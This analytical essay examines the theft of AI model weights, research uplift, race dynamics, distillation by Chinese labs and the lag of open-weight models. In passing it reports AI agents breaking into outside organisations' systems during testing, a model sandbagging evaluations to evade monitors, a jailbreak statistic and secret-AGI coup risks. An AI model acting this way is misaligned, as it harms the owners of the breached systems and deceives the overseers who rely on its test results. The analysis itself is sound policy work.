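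Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also checked the conditions for the theft. They found the prediction that the leading Chinese company would be six months behind in mid-2026 "basically right". A combined index of many benchmarks put the gap at about four months, but they thought this was probably too low, because China did not seem to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They had seen no sign that China had merged its AI companies or made AI computing power a top priority. They also did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached RAND's Level 3, because neither was yet secure against AI agents, though they allowed that the weights alone might be better protected.

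A theft in 2026 might have been easier than in the scenario but less useful to the thief. A state seeking a leading model could have chosen among several competing companies to steal from, but it would have had no single national project ready to receive the model. It would also have gained more from having a better model than from faster research. Faster research could become the larger gain if AI takes over most of the research and the thief has enough chips to benefit.

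## Whether a narrower gap does harm

If a theft brings a rival several months closer to the leader, the leader loses part of its advantage, but nobody else is worse off unless something further happens. The rival might build something dangerous, for example, or the leader might cut back on safety to stay ahead.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Google DeepMind warns that if a highly capable model is stolen, someone is more likely to use it to gain other dangerous abilities. A thief could have a stolen research model write the training code for a new model, then train that model in virology or hacking without safeguards. This is a danger only if the thief wants such an ability, lacks it, and cannot get it more easily some other way.

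Few groups meet all of those conditions. A terrorist group might want help with a pathogen, but it has neither the chips nor the researchers to turn faster AI research into a better model. Most of the states best able to steal weights already have weapons programmes and hackers. And a model that programs well enough to speed up AI research is probably good at hacking too, so the developer may already have to guard the weights under its threshold for cyberattacks.

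The danger is greater if the thief gives away what it builds. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, says Chinese laboratories often publish the weights of models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, although they seem to be moving away from this. A company could use a stolen research model to finish its next model months early and then publish the weights, making the new model available to groups that could never have stolen one. The victim's thresholds would not cover that new model. This is probably the best argument for treating research ability as dangerous in itself, but it depends more on whether the thief publishes its models than on the size of the gap.

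Anthropic also gives an example of a head start that prevented harm. In April 2026 it gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in the browser that month than in all of 2025. If attackers had had an equally good model then, they might have found some of those flaws first. The example shows that a few months can matter, though Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion and the example concerns hacking ability rather than research uplift.

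### Lead time for safety

A leading developer can also use its lead to make its models safer. With a six-month lead, it can pause for four months to study a worrying model and still be first, but if a theft cuts the lead to two months, the same pause puts it behind.

The value of such a pause depends on what the leader does with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

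In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model by Li Gan, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development by almost two-thirds. Gan fitted that figure to another group's judgments about a hypothetical scenario, so it illustrates how valuable the time could be but is not evidence that it would be that valuable.

The record gives little reason to expect that leaders will use a lead this way. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the pace of progress would have to wait for agreement with other companies. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, not because a comfortable lead had made it cautious. Those decisions, along with failed training runs, delayed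 the company by weeks to months, according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*.

Even an unused lead has some value as insurance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between countries, observes that a lead gives the leader time to respond, because a follower must first erase it. If two countries agree to slow down and the trailing one cheats, the leader can notice and speed up again. But if the follower stole the leader's model, it could erase much of that lead in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can take most of it by theft or copying.

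A leader that does not know about a theft, however, still believes it is six months ahead, so it feels no extra pressure to hurry. It may be as careful as before, pause for four months as planned, and lose first place to a rival it thought was far behind.

### Whether a close race is more dangerous

The best-known argument about close races is that they push everyone to cut corners on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company would spend less on safety to develop faster, and its rivals, expecting to drop in the ranking, would cut their own safety spending to keep up. How much they cut depends partly on how close the race is.

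Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modeled this formally in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus s. The firm with the highest score wins and avoids disaster with probability s. A firm values disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the firms.

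Let Δ be the leader's capability lead over the second firm. The second firm can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile whenever s exceeds Δ/e. The leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e when Δ is less than e.

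With an enmity of 1 between the firms, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% risk of disaster, and a theft that cut the lead to 0.2 would raise the risk to 80%. With an enmity of 0.25, the leader could choose 80% safety even with a lead of 0.2, which would leave a 20% risk. So a narrower gap is always worse in this model, but enmity matters just as much. The model's main weakness is that each firm chooses its safety level once and never reacts to what the others do.

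*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster that would ruin both firms becomes possible once the more advanced firm advances beyond that knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate risk, either can happen.

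In one of their examples, the leader starts slightly ahead of its rival and exactly at the limit of what is safe. It slows down and lets the rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The starting gap is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what the leader expects the rival to do. Restraint can even begin at a tie, because neither firm then has a lead to defend. But if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader keeps racing regardless.

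Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. A stolen model used in secret is hidden progress. It narrows the gap without creating the kind of parity that both sides can see, which might let them both slow down.

In Gan's model, each extra laboratory with a real chance of winning gives the others more reason to speed up. A theft could therefore also make matters worse by turning a distant follower into a contender.

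Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

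The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). By the same estimates, a bigger lead went with slightly more risk-taking for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. People also tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and this result was more robust.

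If falling behind does make people reckless, a theft could either increase or reduce recklessness overall. It would put less pressure on the thief, who would no longer be so far behind, but more on the leader if the leader found out.

None of this shows that narrow gaps are dangerous in general. They look most dangerous when at least one side will race whatever the other does and both think losing would be terrible. That may well describe the United States and China, but it describes two American companies less well because one government can regulate both.

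### A copy outside its developer's control

Google DeepMind also fears that someone will run a stolen model "without adequate control and oversight". The thief did not train the model, so it may not know the model's faults, and it lacks the developer's tests and monitoring. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the worst case, in which a state or company steals a model capable of improving itself, gives it plenty of chips without proper controls, and builds a superintelligence it cannot control.

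There is some evidence that likely thieves would be less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are about misuse, and a company that is lax about customers' requests can still supervise its own research models closely.

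The developer's oversight may also be weak. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was supposed to be watching them, and Claude models entered real companies' systems during Anthropic's own tests. A spy agency might isolate a stolen model more strictly than its owner did, if only to keep the theft secret. A rival would also soon have built its own comparable model and supervised it just as badly.

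Theft gives the model a second holder, which increases the chance that something goes wrong. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of losing control of the model, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 10%. The two risks would not really be independent, because both holders would be running the same model with the same hidden faults. But the theft clearly adds a holder whom the developer can't warn when it discovers a fault.

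### Less time for society to adapt

Google's stated reason for Level 3 is that a theft could leave society less able to adapt to powerful AI and govern it. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says the slowness of human work used to leave time between models for researchers to study new abilities and for others to strengthen their defences. He thinks this time is already shrinking, and cites how little of it defenders had to prepare for freely downloadable models as good at hacking as Mythos.

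The difficulty is that a theft does not change when a new ability first exists, because the leader sets that date. If the leader builds a model in March and its rival would have matched it in September, a theft only shortens the wait until a second, perhaps more hostile group has the ability. That wait matters a great deal for cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to fix flaws, but less for harms such as the loss of clerical jobs, which the leader's own customers would cause anyway. Google's argument is much stronger if a theft also leads the leader to hurry, because new abilities would then first appear sooner.

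For a delay to help, society also has to use the time to prepare. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risks were slowing preparations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that bearable harm may prompt a response, predicting that people would panic and ban open-weight models if criminals used them to do billions of dollars of damage. On that view, a few months of delay without such harm might achieve little. The same argument would be reckless for dangers where the first incident could be catastrophic.

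### Whether strong security can be dangerous

All of this assumes that the world is safer when the leader keeps its lead. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives reasons to doubt that assumption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.) The essay predicts that a company which automated its research would keep the automation secret for as long as it could. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide how to use the systems, and could use them to seize power.

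The essay's author had once opposed openness for fear of starting a race, but came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. The essay also points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies. Secrecy of that kind excludes people who might object without stopping the people it was meant to keep out.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists exclusive access to powerful AI among the things that could help a small group take over a country. But it also lists information security among the remedies, presumably because someone who can tamper with a model's weights could give the model a secret loyalty.

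These positions are compatible, because a developer can secure the weights and still tell the public what the model can do. The essay on secret AGI recommends roughly this. Companies would publish their models' abilities and safety cases, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, but nobody outside would get the weights. The author thinks that this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misalignment, and that foreign spies would learn little they did not already know.

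The compromise gets harder as security gets stricter. At Level 3, outside researchers can send requests to a model without seeing its weights. Level 5 would keep the model on an isolated network, which ten thousand academics could not reach. The objection about outside scrutiny is therefore weak against the security Google recommends for research uplift, but considerably stronger against the security a fully automated laboratory might need.

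Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, argues that each step towards better security makes racing to build AGI more attractive. Nobody would profit from building a model if anyone could steal it, whereas if theft were impossible, the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, which is a huge incentive to race. Jordan notes that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI even though several governments could probably have stolen its models, which is an obvious problem for this argument. One likely answer is that a company earns money by serving customers long before a thief can compete for them. Jordan also grants that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

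Gan's model makes the argument more precise. In it, if every laboratory immediately shared all its findings, none could get ahead, and racing laboratories would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the baseline, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to get from automated programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Weak security is a poor substitute for such sharing because it helps only those willing and able to steal, and a theft gives one model to one rival while the other companies compete as before.

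A secure lead could also be dangerous between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A state that can't steal a decisive technology might try to sabotage the data centres instead. This is a serious worry about Levels 4 and 5 for an automated laboratory, but it seems remote for a model that makes a company's programmers faster.

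Wider access to research tools also has benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and that open-source software could eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that neither estimate measures open-weight AI. These benefits come from developers who choose to publish, so a rule against theft reduces them only if it stops a developer from releasing a model it would otherwise have shared.

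### Loss to a company or a country

Companies and governments can want to secure model weights for reasons that have little to do with harm to the world. Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It warns that the Chinese government would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage, and that a neck-and-neck race would discourage safety work. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the company's confidence in such views is unfounded. Bauschard similarly asks how a small lead in AI models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter.

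A theft's effect on the world's safety can differ from the victim's financial loss, depending on who the thief is. If a careless company stole a research model from a careful one, the world would probably be in more danger. If the roles were reversed, the victim would lose just as much money, but the world might be safer. Fears about weapons and poor oversight depend on the thief being more dangerous than the owner. The thief's identity matters less to the fears about racing and adaptation time, but the evidence for those is weaker. Google's framework raises all of these fears except racing.

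The national loss may also be smaller than it looks. Parrack argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that the lead in research is only a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory would still do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart if both had equally capable models. After a theft, the United States would lose months of its lead but keep the chips that could help it rebuild that lead.

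### What the developer does with the uplift

Securing a model's weights against theft doesn't limit how the developer itself uses the model, and that use can do harm without any theft. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors, and that this could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. A developer that doubles its pace does a year's ordinary work in six months, so safety researchers and regulators lose as much time as they would if a six-month lead were lost. The faster pace also gives rivals a reason to hurry, even if the developer's weights are perfectly secure.

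Requiring laboratories to use more of their computing power for safety might not be enough to fix this. In Gan's baseline, three racing laboratories have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, the chance would fall to about 54%. A shared limit on the pace of research would lower it to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

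## How uplift spreads without theft

Securing a model's weights slows a rival only if the rival cannot get the same help more easily some other way, and often it can. The rival's researchers may be able to buy access to the model or train their own model on its answers. If they wait a few months, they may be able to download a free model that is nearly as good.

### Buying access

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents to the public, so a competitor's engineers can have a leading model write and debug their training code for the price of a subscription. American developers refuse customers from some regions, which should keep Chinese laboratories from using these agents.

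*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that get Chinese AI companies past the regional blocks. Some companies use services that offer many models and automatically disguise who is asking. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

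The agencies are mainly worried about copying, but one of their examples is ordinary research uplift. They say MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own software development, including writing, analysing and improving code, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. If this is right, a laboratory subject to a regional block got some of the speed-up from Anthropic's models without stealing any weights.

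Sellers can make this harder. The agencies advise them to look for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use and new accounts that go straight to the maximum, and to share what they find with one another. These checks would probably catch a laboratory with a thousand engineers using the tool sooner than a team of ten. Regional blocks don't stop an American competitor, which can open an account like any other business unless the seller refuses it.

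A customer still gets less than someone who steals the weights, because the seller can read the requests, close the account and keep its newest model to itself. The seller can also subtly alter its responses to suspected copiers, as the agencies recommend, so a researcher with illicit access could never be sure that a bug in code the model wrote was accidental.

Customers do have one advantage over thieves. The model runs on the seller's chips, so customers can use all of their own chips for experiments, while a thief needs some of its chips to run the stolen model. For a laboratory short of chips, paid access might provide much of the benefit of theft.

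A rival that already gets some of the uplift without theft gains less by stealing the weights. In the earlier example of a leader moving at twice the ordinary pace, a rival that stole the weights and got half of the speed-up gained six extra months of progress over a year. If that rival were already getting 30% of the speed-up as a customer, the theft would add only 2.4 months.

This reasoning fails for a model that the developer does not sell. A company close to automating its research might keep its best model for its own staff. Rivals could then neither rent the model nor copy its answers, so stealing the weights would be much more attractive.

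### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that wants a better coding model might send the teacher a large set of programming problems and collect its answers, along with the reasoning behind them where available. It then discards the bad answers, for instance by running each program against tests, and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written. The company then tests the student and sends the teacher more problems of the kinds the student still handles poorly.

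This saves money because the teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error that produced good answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the three US agencies call the technique legitimate and useful in itself. They object to companies using it on someone else's model at large scale and against the seller's terms.

The student only approximates the teacher. It learns from the answers the company collected, so it may learn nothing about abilities that the prompts never brought out. Someone with the teacher's weights has all of its abilities at once. They could also distil the model more efficiently, because the weights let them compute the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, as well as see the word it outputs.

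### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In the advisory, published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and say it gives them "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, though the summary containing this claim has no figures for either.

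The evidence is mostly lists of the models each company copied and the skills it wanted. For example, the agencies say Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and sought help with software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The entries for Moonshot and DeepSeek contain no account records or token counts that an outsider could check. The agencies may have good reasons to keep these secret, but readers have to take the attribution on trust.

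Some details of the agencies' account do not fit. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates those models to August and September 2025. A later version of one of the DeepSeek models in question came out in December 2025, so the agencies may have given the wrong period. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had already given away.

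China rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The state-run Global Times reported in *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) that Mao had not read the specific reports. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

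The ministry's point about common practice is true of the technique but does not answer the complaint about disguised accounts.

### How much distillation explains

The billions of tokens allegedly collected are a small amount by the AI industry's standards. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that Fireworks AI alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so the collected tokens could make up only a tiny part of a Chinese model's training data. They could still matter a great deal, because the later stages of training use far fewer examples and depend much more on their quality.

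The dates for Kimi K3 also suggest a limited role for at least its newest teacher, Claude Fable 5. Figures in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June 2026, and British and American government testers had published results for Kimi K3 by 23 July. Unless Moonshot had early access, it had about six weeks at most to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, which is enough time to refine a model but not to build one. Kimi K3 also scored only about as well as the best public models of late April, before Fable 5 was released.

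Denain and Wu found that Z.ai and MiniMax also used most of their research computing for things other than final training runs. A company that mostly copied would need fewer experiments, although some of that computing may have been used to process copied data.

In their December 2026 post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer sort the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. The homegrown part consists of domestic chips, talent and data. The part derived from the United States includes distillation, smuggled chips, spying, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the uplift from using American models. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it looks relatively fixable. Their claim is more cautious than the agencies' and probably reflects the public evidence better.

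Distillation may still be difficult to stop. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers could stop direct attacks fairly easily, but could not so easily stop companies from buying other people's conversations with their models. The buyer doesn't need an account with the developer.

### Whether research ability passes from teacher to student

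Kimi K3's uneven results suggest that a student model learns mainly what the teacher's owner lets customers see. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of that skill, even if they included plenty of ordinary programming.

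The next Chinese model complicates this explanation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a September report for Anthropic, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Z.ai, one of the six accused companies, must have either got round the filters or developed the skill some other way. Either way, blocking the skill in a paid product did not keep it out of Chinese models for long.

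Filters would help even less with AI research, because the help that developers sell is what a rival would want to copy. Programming skill is also easy to distil because a computer can check the answers. Judgment about which experiment to run next is harder to distil, since the rival might have to run the experiments to find out which advice was good.

Tests of hacking ability give some indirect support for this distinction. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks that require many steps, it matched only a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests, and neither comparison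 shows whether distillation caused the difference.

Distillation probably passes on engineering skills better than scientific judgment. This is only partly reassuring for developers, because much of today's research uplift comes from engineering. A student model that is mediocre at choosing experiments could still save a rival's researchers a lot of time.

### How far behind open-weight models are

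Anyone can use an open-weight model, including groups that could never steal or distil a closed one. Raschka uses an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counts the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to the day its own weights became public.

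Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

Other groups find longer lags, especially in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and found that closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January 2026. It had put the average at three months in an earlier version of the analysis.

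Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) may contain the measure closest to research work. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 4.4 months, so the closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
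| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

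The trend is unclear. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But followers often improve quickly while they have a leader's results to imitate, so their faster progress does not mean they will overtake the leader. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects what people wanted to test when they made it.

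None of these measures shows how far a model lags in research uplift. A model three months behind on a general index could be much further behind as a research assistant if it were still weak at long tasks. It could also be almost as useful as the leading model if most of the time saved came from routine coding. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

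### What a few months mean for security

The published lags start when a closed model goes on sale, but its developer may have used it internally for some time first. Suppose a leader starts using a new research model in January and sells access from April, and an equally good open-weight model appears in July. A rival that steals the weights in January gets them three months before it could buy access and six months before it could download a substitute. A rival that steals them in June gets them only one month before the substitute appears.

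With the same figures as before, the January theft gives the rival about two months of ordinary progress through faster research. The rival gains 1.5 months between January and April, when it would otherwise have no comparable help, and another 0.6 months between April and July, when it could have used the model as a customer. After that, the stolen weights speed up its research no more than the free ones would. The theft also gives the rival a better model to build on six months early, which may be worth more than the faster research.

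So stronger security delays others' access to a given level of uplift by months rather than years, and it helps mostly before the model goes on sale. But a developer with strong security gets this benefit again with each new model, so the leader could stay a few months ahead indefinitely even if none of its models stayed exclusive for long. Those months would matter more if research sped up, since each would contain more progress.

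The lag also depends partly on distillation and paid access. If Chinese developers rely heavily on these routes, closing them would delay their open-weight models and keep secure weights exclusive for longer. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American laboratories slowed down. A follower that depends on American models would slow down too, while one with its own research programme would keep advancing. We can't tell from today's lag which kind of follower the Chinese companies are.

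### Publishing a model that speeds up research

A developer that tightens security because a model speeds up research would seem to have an equally good reason not to publish the model's weights. Google DeepMind still allows for publishing them. It accepts weaker security for a model past either of its research thresholds, including a model that can fully automate AI research, if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google does not say how it would weigh the benefits against the risks.

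Google requires deployment safeguards before any outside release, which makes the clause narrower than it looks. Monitoring and refusals do not last once anyone can run and retrain the model, so Google could justify publishing the weights only if it thought it was acceptable for almost anyone to have the model's research ability.

That might be true if an equally capable open-weight model already existed, because releasing another would add little risk. If none existed, publishing the weights would give every rival what a theft would give only one, and the developer could never undo it. The developer therefore has good reason to withhold a model that crosses an uplift threshold while it is clearly ahead of the open-weight models, and to reconsider once they catch up. With lags of three to seven months, outside researchers would not have to wait very long.

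The case for publishing sooner is stronger in cybersecurity than in AI research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, while a critic in the article replies that attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. Research uplift has no such direct defensive use. Publishing a research model would help academics and safety researchers, but it would also help every laboratory trying to build a more powerful model.

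Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open access to their models in stages, as evidence accumulates that they can manage the risks. They note that the industry has no common standard for when to release a model, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A developer that withholds its weights controls only its own contribution. The best open-weight model in December 2026 came from Moonshot, so an American company would not have delayed anyone by keeping a less capable model secret.

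## Deciding when a model has reached the uplift threshold

A leading model stays ahead of anything rivals can buy or download for only a few months. If its developer takes half a year to establish that the model has crossed an uplift threshold, the weights will have lost much of their value to a thief by the time stronger security is in place. That security will still protect the next model, but to protect this one, the developer has to recognise much sooner that it has crossed the threshold.

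### Google's own progress as evidence

Google DeepMind may use its own rate of progress in AI research, alongside tests, as evidence of how much a model speeds up that research. Google does a great deal of AI research, and it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities in this area. For most other dangers, a company's own work does not show what its model makes possible. Google has no bioweapons programme, for example, so it has to guess what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Google DeepMind says its tests for such dangers must be conservative because other people may put far more effort into drawing out these abilities than it puts into testing for them.

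This argument is good but limited. A test covers a few dozen tasks, while a research department uses a model on everything it does. Progress is also harder to fake than a test score. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. If a model did that on a research test but still sped up the company's work, the speed-up would show that the test had understated its ability.

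A state programme is the obvious counterexample, but probably not a strong one yet. A new government laboratory would have few of the important frontier AI researchers, so it is unlikely to outdo Google at AI research in general. But it could put more effort than Google into one stolen model, for instance by retraining it on data Google never used and giving it most of the available chips.

A rival with different methods is a bigger problem for the argument, because Google's progress shows what a model adds to Google's way of working. If Google's researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, a model that writes code instantly will barely speed them up, while a rival held up by programming could gain much more from the same weights. Google may well do more AI research than anyone else, but it may not be the best at using AI to do it. It could be slow to change its habits, and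 if it measured its progress before its staff had learned to use a model heavily, it would learn little about what heavy use could achieve.

An accurate measurement of progress does not establish what caused it, because a company that buys more chips and hires more people will also speed up. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only tentatively attribute most of the acceleration there to AI.

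Judging a speed-up also requires a baseline, and Google's threshold refers to "historical rates" without naming a period. If progress gets 20% faster every six months, someone who compares each year with the last will always see a speed-up of 1.44 times. That might never seem substantial, even though progress after three years will be about three times as fast as at the start.

### Why the locks may come late

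Google's threshold for acceleration applies to a model that people have already used to speed up AI development. Read literally, this means the recommendation of Level 3 security applies only after there is evidence of the speedup. If Google finished a model in January and its researchers started using it, there might not be enough evidence until July to say that progress had become substantially faster. By then, a rival that was six months behind in January might have an equally good model.

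The timing of Google's tests adds to the problem, because research uplift begins when the company's own staff start using a model, which may be months before any release. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first release to outsiders. It also runs lighter checks during development, and can test more often if progress speeds up.

Google's remedy is to set an alert threshold below the real one. Google can base the alert threshold on test results, expert judgment and other information, so a model can reach it before anyone has used the model for research. When a model reaches it, Google examines how close the model is to the real threshold and draws up a response plan, which will usually include the recommended security. If the model is far from the real threshold, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

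How much warning the alert gives depends on the distance between the alert threshold and the real one. Google designs the alert to catch a model that might cross the real threshold before the next full assessment. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a crossing, but the time between assessments is unrelated to the time it takes to build a secure data centre. If Google assessed its models every three months, the alert might come only three months before a model crossed the real threshold.

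A rough calculation shows how early an alert would have to come. Kokotajlo estimated in August that the speed AI adds to programmers' work was doubling every five months. The calculation assumes that the speed AI adds to overall progress grows at the same rate, and that the real threshold is a progress multiplier of 2.

| Time needed to put security in place | Multiplier at which the alert must go off |
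|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.66 |
| 6 months | 1.44 |
| 12 months | 1.19 |
| 24 months | 1.04 |

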